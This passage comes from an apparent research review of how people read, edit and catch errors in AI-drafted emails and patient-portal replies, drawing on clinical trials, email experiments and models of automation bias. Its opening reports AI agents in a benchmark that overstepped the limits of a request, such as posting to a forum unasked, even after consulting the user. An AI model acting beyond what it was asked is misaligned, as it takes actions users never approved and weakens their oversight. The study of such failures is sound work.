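The agents chose when to ask questions, and did so in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Caution may lead an agent both to ask more questions and to overstep less. Some tasks may also make the limits of the request more obvious, which could prompt a question and make it easier to stay within them. After the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a question. Differences between the models are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but tasks within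 one domain can still differ a great deal.

Any question the agent asked before completing the task also counted as consulting the user, whatever the question was about. An agent could have asked which file to use and then posted to a forum without asking, or posted first and asked something afterwards. This may partly explain why agents overstepped in roughly 300 runs in which they had consulted the user.

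Even if asking did cause some of the improvement, the simulated user was far better at answering than a real one. The researchers gave it a list of the forbidden actions and told it to refuse any that the agent proposed. It was always available and never tired of questions. By contrast, most testers in Anthropic's coding study let a dangerous command through. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the link as causal. Such a study could randomly assign agents to ask or not ask before sending the same emails, and the people answering could be ones who had other work to do.

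## How much people read and edit the drafts

A draft protects the user from a wrong price or an extra recipient only if the user reads it before sending. Users are more likely to read it properly if checking takes less effort than writing. Researchers can't observe reading directly, so they infer it from which button people click, how long they keep a message open and how much of the text they change before sending it.

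### What the measures miss

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | Share of offered drafts that people start from or send | Someone may start from a draft and then delete nearly all of it |
| Edit distance | Insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the message sent | One changed digit can matter more than a new paragraph |
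| Share sent unchanged | Drafts that go out exactly as written | Approval and neglect look the same |
| Reading time | Usually the time from opening the incoming message to starting a reply | It also covers reading the incoming message, looking things up and interruptions |

Suppose the agent drafts two sentences for the consultant: "Tuesday at three works for me. The price is £4,800." The consultant spends three minutes finding the September agreement and changes the figure to £5,200. Two digits change, so the edit distance is 2. Adding "Hope you're well." at the start without checking anything gives an edit distance of 18, including the space after the greeting.

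If the price in the draft had been right, a consultant who spent the same three minutes checking it would have scored zero, the same as someone who sent the draft without reading it. Reading time could distinguish the two only if it included the minutes spent in the other thread.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls edit distance a superficial metric for these drafts. The researchers expected obvious flaws to discourage clinicians from using a draft, while subtler errors of reasoning might go unnoticed. If they are right, drafts that people use with few changes contain a disproportionate share of the errors that are hardest to see.

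### Experiments with email

The mobile email study, *Content-Driven Local Response*, included two experiments that recorded editing. In the first, 17 people received two made-up emails a day for five days and could answer individual sentences by picking from suggestions. They composed 30% of their replies entirely from suggestions and made no edits afterwards. But they accepted about nine suggestions per email, one at a time, so they had at least looked at the parts. The 30% is therefore a poor guide to how often people send a finished draft unedited.

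The second experiment is closer to that situation. Its 126 participants each answered nine emails on their own phones. For three of the emails, they used a tool that generated the whole reply. They sent 77.8% of those replies without editing them by hand. When they did edit, the average edit distance was 65 characters, or about a dozen words.

However, the participants had other ways to shape a reply. They typed a prompt before generating anything in 82% of cases, and they rejected 28% of first drafts and asked for another, presumably after reading some of the draft. A product that prepares drafts in advance doesn't get this guidance.

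The experiment also gives some evidence of how many unchanged replies reflected neglect. Each task came with a briefing, which the model didn't see, containing facts for the reply, such as a date when the participant was unavailable. Of the replies people typed themselves, 13% left out a key point from the briefing, compared with 18% of those from the whole-reply tool. Across both AI designs in the study, people generated 83 replies without giving the model any input, and 49% of those missed a key point. Anyone who compared such a reply with the briefing should have noticed the omission, so many of these participants either didn't check or didn't mind.

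The participants had less reason to care about the drafts than people writing to real correspondents. They were earning about £10 an hour, gained nothing by taking longer and would never hear from the people they wrote to. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made participants more willing to accept whatever the AI offered. Checking was also unusually easy, because participants could reopen a briefing screen containing the facts with a tap, whereas the consultant has to remember that a second thread exists before looking for it.

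Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested ResQ, a system that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions and writes a reply from the user's answers. Twelve people in Japan answered six emails with ResQ, six with an ordinary prompt-based tool and six unaided. With ResQ, they worked most efficiently and reported the lowest workload, but felt less in control of the content. The researchers measured efficiency as characters in the final reply per second, which favours a tool that writes long replies.

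The researchers then had people use ResQ in their own Gmail accounts for five days. The eight participants whose experience they analysed sent 127 replies with it. To protect privacy, the researchers did not store or look at the text, so the evidence on editing comes from interviews. One participant reported checking the content carefully. Another said that replying had become "like an assembly line", and later couldn't remember something from the emails when a professor asked about it. A third worried about eventually trusting the AI so much that they would stop reviewing emails at all, though five days is too short to show whether that happens.

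### What clinicians do with their drafts

The best field data come from clinicians who answer patients' messages. They are writing real replies to people they are responsible for, and hospital systems log when they open a message, start a reply and send it. Most of the hospitals in these studies use Epic's record system, which shows the patient's message with an AI draft and two buttons, one to start a reply from the draft and one to start a blank reply.

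*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied this system at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024, examining 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%). By the researchers' measure, only 227 of those (43%, or about a quarter of all replies) kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

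In the other 302 cases, the clinician chose the draft and then replaced almost all of it. The researchers suggest that some clinicians clicked the wrong button, and others may have noticed the draft's problems only once they started editing. Either way, the 58% overstates how much the drafts contributed.

Among clinicians who kept a substantial part of a draft, the typical overlap between the draft and the sent message was 86% by one standard measure of shared words, but only 51% by another. The researchers give an example of changes that mattered. A patient had asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft's advice was to wait until the three weeks in which the virus can linger had passed. The doctor changed this to four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added some sympathy.

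The first American trials, in 2023, found lower use. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared five weeks with drafts to an earlier five weeks without them for 162 clinicians at Stanford. The average clinician used 20% of the drafts available when they replied. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. Only five of the 43 clinicians who answered its survey agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

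These rates have different denominators:

| Study | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Replies started from a draft, out of replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| Garcia and colleagues | The same, but pooling everybody's replies | About 14% |
| English and colleagues | Drafts used, out of all drafts generated | 12% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies started from a draft, out of all replies | 58% |
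| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies that kept more than a tenth of the draft, out of all replies | 25% |

The two Stanford figures differ because an average over clinicians gives someone who answered five messages the same weight as someone who answered 200. The Dutch clinicians had chosen to take part and had first completed an online course, which may have excluded the least interested.

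*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, only seven of which took place in live record systems. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. Use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and still reported low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

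Clinicians in these pilots clearly did not approve whatever the AI offered. That is encouraging for the second premise, but a low utilisation rate doesn't prove that they read the drafts carefully. A clinician who ignores four drafts out of five may have read and rejected them, or may click the blank reply out of habit. The drafts that matter most for safety are the ones clinicians used, and the utilisation rate doesn't measure how closely they read those.

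*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes several examples of edited drafts from a trial in San Diego. In one, a patient had reported that a pharmacy stocked a particular dose of a drug, and the draft offered to write a new prescription for it. The doctor kept most of the draft, including the holiday greetings, the comment on a vaccine and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but changed the most important part, replacing the offer with a worry about the strength of the dose and a question about side effects.

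By default, San Diego's drafts also ended with a line telling the patient that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message. A message could therefore include this line even if the doctor had changed nothing.

### When doctors leave a draft alone

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) recorded much lighter editing. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft directly, or by telling the AI what to change. When they edited directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%).

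The timings suggest that the doctors read the drafts they left unedited, but only briefly. Answers in this condition took 27.9 seconds on average, and edited ones took 50.2 seconds, so the 110 unedited answers must have averaged about 21 seconds. A typical answer was about 60 words long, which takes roughly 15 seconds to read at a normal pace. Twenty-one seconds is therefore enough time to read the question and the draft once, but not to look anything up.

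These doctors rarely needed to look anything up, because they perform at least ten cataract operations a week. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the lightly edited drafts as more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch. They judged seven of the edited drafts harmful, compared with 14 of the answers written from scratch.

Users may leave a draft unchanged because they approve of it or didn't check it, but the interviews show that some also knowingly leave in advice they disagree with. One surgeon would have said to wait two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Several colleagues described doing the same, and one worried that the AI's answers were changing how the doctors thought.

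Users who accept drafts that differ from what they would have written lose some control, even when they read every word. A consultant might accept a draft that offers Tuesday when Wednesday would be better, or that promises a report "by Friday" when they would have written "early next week". A reviewer couldn't mark either as a missed error. Over many emails, though, the user's commitments would drift toward whatever the software tends to propose.

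### Whether drafts save time

The San Diego trial provides the clearest early evidence because it had comparison groups. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and another 70 doctors got none. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by an estimated 21.8%. In the group that started first, the median rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Writing time didn't change by more than chance could explain, and replies became 17.9% longer. These figures cover all the doctors' replies, including those they started from a blank page.

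At Stanford, reading and writing times barely changed either. The Dutch study shows where the time may go, because it separates replies by how much of the draft survived:

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft and kept more than a tenth | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Started from the draft and kept less than a tenth | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

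Because these are medians, the first two columns don't add up to the third. Clinicians who kept much of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and the four-second difference in the total could easily be chance. More clinicians abandoned a draft than kept one, and those who abandoned it took the longest. The clinicians chose how to start each reply, so the groups may have been answering different kinds of message. Still, there is no sign in these figures that drafts saved this hospital time overall.

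The Indian surgeons saved time with the AI's drafts, taking 27.9 seconds per answer compared with 52.0 from scratch. Nearly all of the saving came from answers they left unedited, since editing a draft took almost as long as writing from scratch. Answers they corrected by telling the AI what to change took even longer, at 85.3 seconds, partly because they had to check whether each instruction had worked. Users may face the same delay if they can correct an email only by sending instructions back to the agent, as with some approval prompts.

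Drafts may reduce effort even when they don't save time. Among the 73 Stanford clinicians who answered surveys both before and after the trial, the average task-load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. There was no comparison group, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer, but the drop is large. Starting from an imperfect draft may feel easier than starting from nothing, even if it takes as long, and that would make people want to keep the tool.

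Office workers appear to have gained more. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms, in which randomly chosen workers got access to its Copilot tools. People who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. The average saving among everyone given access, whether or not they used it, was 1.3 hours a week. These are Microsoft's figures for its own product, but the random assignment makes them much stronger evidence than a customer survey.

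The experiment measured Copilot as a whole, which also summarises emails and meetings, so drafts may account for only part of the saving. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Those who used the tool spent half an hour less a week reading email. Workers with Copilot answered as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, so at least some of the time saved was reading time. If people read summaries instead of the emails, they may also have less information to check a draft against.

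### What Dartmouth measured

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians but did not observe anybody editing a draft, so the large sample does not make this better evidence about editing time than the hospital trials.

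*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' draft answers to patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written without the drafts. The hospital network did not use these models for live messages. The researchers used about 144,000 conversations as training data and ran tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

A language model acted as judge. It took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft. If *M* is the content that matches, *A* is what the clinician would have to add and *D* is what they would have to delete, then

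precision = *M* / (*M* + *D*)

recall = *M* / (*M* + *A*)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has three sentences, the clinician's reply has two, and one of them matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and the score is 0.4. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 as a 40% reduction in editing work, assuming that adding and deleting take equal effort. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26.

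This method can't support the announcement's main claim. The score never falls below zero, so it always implies some saving compared with writing from scratch, and it doesn't measure time. Deleting a sentence also usually takes less effort than composing one.

The score probably also exaggerates how much people would edit. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the reply scored only 0.24, slightly below the best models. Two competent people evidently answer the same patient quite differently, and the method counts every difference as an edit. The Indian surgeons, by contrast, left many drafts unchanged even though they would have written them differently.

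Comparing the drafts with clinicians' own replies helps show why clinicians discard drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special prompting or training did so in only 2% of drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, whereas the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant, so the doctor would have had to replace the AI's reply rather than edit it.

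The same problem could arise with the consultant's client. The best reply might be "Let me check the price with my colleague", but an agent that has found a figure will tend to state it.

The Dartmouth team leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, says doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages when they use drafts. He guesses that they would benefit substantially only if they had to change less than 30% of a draft. The first figure is anecdotal, but both fit the pattern in the Dutch and Indian timings.

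### From patient messages to ordinary email

Clinicians probably read drafts more carefully than most people do, because a mistake can injure a patient and the clinician is professionally responsible for it. Their messages are also harder to draft. The Dutch hospital had told its model not to give medical advice, although many patients were asking for it. Meeting confirmations are easier to draft, so users of ordinary email might edit less because their drafts need fewer changes, as well as because they read them less carefully.

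The share of drafts sent unchanged in a real inbox may therefore lie somewhere between the 2.6% that Afshar's clinicians used with few or no edits and the 77.8% in the phone experiment. That range is too wide to be of much practical use, and the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a percentage of all drafts and the second is a percentage of only the replies that people sent.

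Utilisation rates are even harder to transfer from Epic to a tool such as Fyxer, because the two present the choice differently. In Epic, the clinician chooses between a draft and a blank page each time. Fyxer puts the draft in the thread before the user opens it, so a user who wants a blank page has to clear the draft first. More people will probably start from a draft that is already there, whatever its quality.

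Drafts have also improved since most of these trials, which used GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians reviewed answers to 51 messages and judged, without making the edits, that those from two models run by their own hospital would need less editing than Epic's drafts. Better drafts should save more time, but they also give people less reason to read closely. The trials lasted a few months at most, and in Anthropic's coding study, testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands over a single session.

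The variation between kinds of work is more likely to carry over to offices. In the Dutch hospital, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%, although both had the same software and prompts. An office would probably see similar gaps between people who mostly arrange meetings and people who negotiate contracts, so a company-wide average would describe neither group well.

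A mail provider could learn more by recording whether users open the earlier thread, the calendar or an attachment before sending a draft. Opening the September thread would be much better evidence that the consultant checked the email than any number of changed words. It still wouldn't show whether the consultant noticed the old price, so researchers have also run a simulation with errors planted in the drafts.

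## Whether people notice factual errors in drafts

A user can read every word of a draft and still miss a mistake. How easily they find one depends largely on where they have to look.

The consultant can catch some errors just by reading the draft attentively, such as a reply to the client that proposes Tuesday in the first line and ends "see you on Wednesday". The old price of £4,800 is harder to catch because it looks as plausible as the new price of £5,200, and only the September thread contradicts it. The consultant has to doubt the figure, or at least remember that thread, to think of checking it.

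An omission is even harder to notice. Suppose the September agreement was £5,200 plus travel, and the draft mentions only the £5,200. Every sentence in the draft is true, so checking each one against the mailbox would reveal no error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find such a gap is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That is too strong for most email, because the incoming message usually shows what the reply has to cover. But it does apply to the travel costs here, because the client never asked about them.

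Some evidence supports this order, though it comes from different tasks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people followed wrong AI answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. Human readers may differ from software, but they too have to notice something that isn't on the page.

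### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The closest test of the third premise is a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI drafts answering patients' messages, and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe:

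| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medication | A close reading of the draft |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| A possible blood clot treated as less urgent than it was | The patient's message and medical judgement |
| No mention of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a reply about a sick child | The patient's message, and the idea of a diagnosis absent from the draft |

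At least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error in a set of four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. One draft attributed a child's illness to a stomach virus, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five doctors noticed the omission in it.

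Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. Counting edited drafts would therefore overstate how many doctors read carefully.

The doctors did not realize they were missing errors. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Users' confidence that they would catch a mistake is therefore weak evidence that they do, especially since email users may never learn about the errors they missed.

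Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the omission of ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed the misspelt medication, a difference too small to show that omissions are harder to catch than typing errors. Some doctors may have seen the typing error and thought it too trivial to fix.

The small sample also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate could be from about 41% to 85%. The study used only one example of each error, and the error might have been easier or harder to notice in a different message about a blood clot.

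The simulated setting could have made the doctors either more or less likely to notice errors. No real patients were at risk, so the doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work. But they also weren't interrupted as they would be on a normal day, and more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, which gave them more chances to become suspicious than a good agent would.

Everyone in the study worked from drafts, so it can't show how often the same doctors would have made such mistakes without them. A doctor writing from scratch could also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. In the Indian cataract study, other doctors found fewer harmful answers among the edited drafts than among those written from scratch. A high miss rate means that review is a poor safeguard against errors in drafts, but drafts don't necessarily make messages worse overall.

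### How a draft shapes the reply

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The Lancet Digital Health*), helps explain how a careful reader can repeat a draft's mistake. In Boston in 2023, six radiation oncologists answered messages from made-up cancer patients in their own words, then edited drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each doctor handled 26 messages both ways.

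The doctors also rated the unedited drafts. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's problem was or what to do about it. These figures don't show how many dangerous passages remained after editing.

The edited replies were much more similar to the drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote themselves. They averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the doctors' own replies. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include instructions to come in for an examination, and more likely to include explanations of the condition and self-care suggestions. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ detectably from that in the drafts.

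Agreement between doctors on what to tell the same patient rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they started from the model's drafts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment, not just its wording. The drafts could also have reminded everyone of useful points. Either way, shared drafts can lead to shared mistakes. If a draft underrates a symptom, six doctors who start from it may all underrate that symptom, whereas six writing alone would probably make different mistakes.

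Current models are much better than GPT-4, although Dartmouth reported in July 2026 that AI drafts to patients could still introduce errors and unnecessary details. How a finished draft influences its reader depends less on the model, and a better-written draft may well have more influence.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results: people follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the machine did not point out. For example, a consultant might confirm an incorrect figure of £4,800 because it is in the draft, or forget the travel costs because the draft doesn't mention them.

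People miss errors partly because seeing an answer narrows what they consider. Biro and Ratwani suggest that once the AI has supplied an expected diagnosis, less likely ones become harder to think of, and that people are less critical of a draft that agrees with what they already believe. A consultant who half-remembers the spring quotation would probably feel reassured to see it in the reply.

Whether people notice errors also depends on how they work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. An agent that drafts a reply before the user has opened the incoming email makes it easy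 to respond without first understanding the email.

Attention also drops when errors are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes it in people who classify images of blood cells. When abnormal cells are rare, people answer "normal" more often and miss more of the abnormal ones. Biro's team thought a similar effect may have influenced their doctors, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, but they did not test this by varying the number of faulty drafts.

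*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes from the same effect that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking less accurate output, because the few remaining errors are so easy to miss. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate, but consultants aren't paid extra to stay alert while reading their own email.

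### Checking AI text outside medicine

In experiments with other kinds of text, miss rates vary widely depending on how hard the checking is. In one of the easier cases, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*) showed 162 members of the public facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked whether each was correct. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong.

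One group had the full article to check against. They accepted 71.5% of the answers and judged 85.7% correctly. Both figures include the correct answers that people accepted. Accuracy adds the wrong answers they caught, while acceptance adds the ones they missed, so

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − 2 × miss rate)

which gives a miss rate of about 26%. These people had no other job than checking, knew which document held the answer and spent about 46 seconds on each fact they judged correctly. The consultant has none of those advantages with the price.

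In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. When it gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, they accepted it 78% of the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the figure applies to cases where readers can't rely on their own knowledge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that, on questions where the model's confidence was low, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

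Professional experience doesn't stop people from missing errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites a study of management consultants in which researchers picked a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

The results for legal review are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers relied on some incorrect AI recommendations but caught most of them, and that good recommendations improved their accuracy more than incorrect ones reduced it. The reviewers judged each case one requirement at a time, which may have helped. Someone checking an email usually has no list of requirements to work through, and could miss a wrong figure in a subordinate clause.

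### How many errors go out

The number of faulty messages a user sends is the number of drafts multiplied by the share that contain an error and by the user's miss rate. If 5% of 1,000 drafts contain an error, 50 drafts are faulty. A user with a 70% miss rate, a little worse than that of the doctors in Biro's study, sends 35 of them, while a user with a 10% miss rate sends five.

Now suppose a better model cuts the faulty drafts from 50 to ten:

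| Faulty drafts in 1,000 | Miss rate | Faulty messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 35 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 |

When the model makes a fifth as many errors, a careful user who stays careful sends one faulty message instead of five. If the improvement leads the same user to relax and miss half of the errors, they send five again. At a 70% miss rate, they send seven.

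But somebody who already misses 70% of errors can't get much worse. Even if they stop reading drafts, ten faulty messages go out with a better model instead of 35. The danger that better models will make people careless is therefore greatest for those who check well now. If most users resemble the doctors in Biro's study, their correspondents will receive fewer faulty messages as models improve, even if the users never check more carefully.

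These figures also hold only if the number of drafts stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which each review becomes more accurate but the total harm rises, because AI has tripled the number of cases. Similarly, if an agent halved the error rate but led its user to send three times as many emails, the user would send 50% more errors, assuming they still missed the same share of them.

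#### When checking less is reasonable

Relaxing isn't necessarily careless. Lijo models a person who spends just enough time checking to keep the total cost low. In the model, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* is the time needed to fix an error found before sending, and *c* is the time it costs to sort out one that goes out. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts, *q*, is above

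*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

and the best time to spend on each draft is then κ × ln(*q* / *q*†).

Suppose the consultant needs three minutes on average to find an error and one minute to fix it, while an error that reaches a client takes up 301 minutes of the consultant's time. Catching an error then saves 300 minutes, so the threshold is 3/300, or 1%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the consultant should check each one for about 4.8 minutes. That catches 80% of the errors, and ten faulty emails per 1,000 go out. If a better model reduces the share of faulty drafts to 2%, the best checking time falls to about 2.1 minutes. That catches only half of the errors, so ten faulty emails per 1,000 still go out.

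Under these assumptions, a better model saves the consultant time but doesn't benefit the clients until fewer than 1% of drafts are faulty. This is a theoretical result by Lijo, an independent researcher, and it holds exactly only if the chance of finding an error rises in a particular way with time spent checking. But it explains why better drafts might not lead to fewer mistakes, even if everyone behaves sensibly.

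The model also requires users to know how often the agent is wrong. If 5% of drafts are faulty but the consultant believes only 0.5% are, it is sensible for the consultant not to check at all, and all 50 errors go out. Lijo tested this kind of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

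To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are faulty, the consultant would have to check about 300 of them thoroughly and find no errors. Those drafts would also have to be of the same kind, because accuracy on meeting times is weak evidence of accuracy on prices.

### Links, highlights and forced questions

Much of the research on helping people check AI text compares what to show beside an answer. The two experiments with members of the public allow a rough comparison:

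| Study | What people could see beside the AI's answer | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | The full article | About 26% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three relevant paragraphs from it | About 19% |
| Irons and colleagues | An AI's explanation | About 60% |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | An explanation | 83% |
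| Kim and colleagues | An explanation and links | 77% |

The figures for Irons and colleagues come from the formula above. Both experiments support showing people the evidence rather than telling them why the answer is right. Showing people the relevant paragraphs also cut the time per correct judgement from 46 seconds to 33. Explanations cut it to 25 seconds, but largely by persuading people to accept the answer. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

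*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar result with fact-checking. Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict as well helped more when it was right, but did more harm when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

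Links helped in Kim's experiment even though people clicked them only about a quarter of the time. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would be a problem in an inbox. If the agent took the price from the spring quotation, it would link to that quotation, and a consultant who clicked would find the same £4,800 there. The sources in both experiments were mostly accurate and relevant, so neither experiment tested genuine but outdated sources. To help the consultant catch the wrong price, the software would have to look for emails that give a different one, or at least show the quotation's date beside the figure.

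Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that doctors know what to verify, but they don't report testing this. Kim and colleagues cite several studies of ways to mark or word the uncertain parts of an answer, which found that some help and others don't. In the consultant's draft, highlighting every price and date would at least draw attention to the figure that needs checking. But it can't mark travel costs that the draft omits, and readers may pay less attention to everything that isn't highlighted.

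Another approach makes users answer a question before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up council minutes. Three of the tasks contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind the AI's plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

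The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than the group with the what-if question but not significantly fewer than the group with no question. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either question to an email tool. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so user preference would be a poor basis for choosing a check.

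*AI Watchdog* reports that steps such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. However, *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing people to think first made the bias worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* found no comparable sign of over-reliance when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

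An inbox agent could ask the consultant "What price did you agree?" before showing the draft reply. Without a draft to agree with, the consultant would have to remember the September agreement or do the three-minute search that the draft seemed to make unnecessary. Questions like this are worth asking when an email states a price or makes a promise, but not for every email.

A second AI could do some of the checking instead. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30, and different systems found different ones. An agent could send each draft to another model with access to the whole mailbox and show the user any conflict it finds. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a checker that raises too many will teach people to dismiss its warnings. Adding a label such as "checked by AI" to drafts with no detected conflicts could also do harm. Irons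 and colleagues told people that a different AI had checked each answer, and those people accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right.

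## Whether people notice a wrong tone, and how recipients react

A tonal error is wording that is accurate but wrong for the relationship, perhaps because it is too warm, too formal or apologetic without cause. Suppose a client asks a consultant to move Thursday's meeting, and the consultant's agent drafts a reply that begins "I sincerely apologise for any inconvenience." The consultant has nothing to apologise for, since the client is the one moving the meeting.

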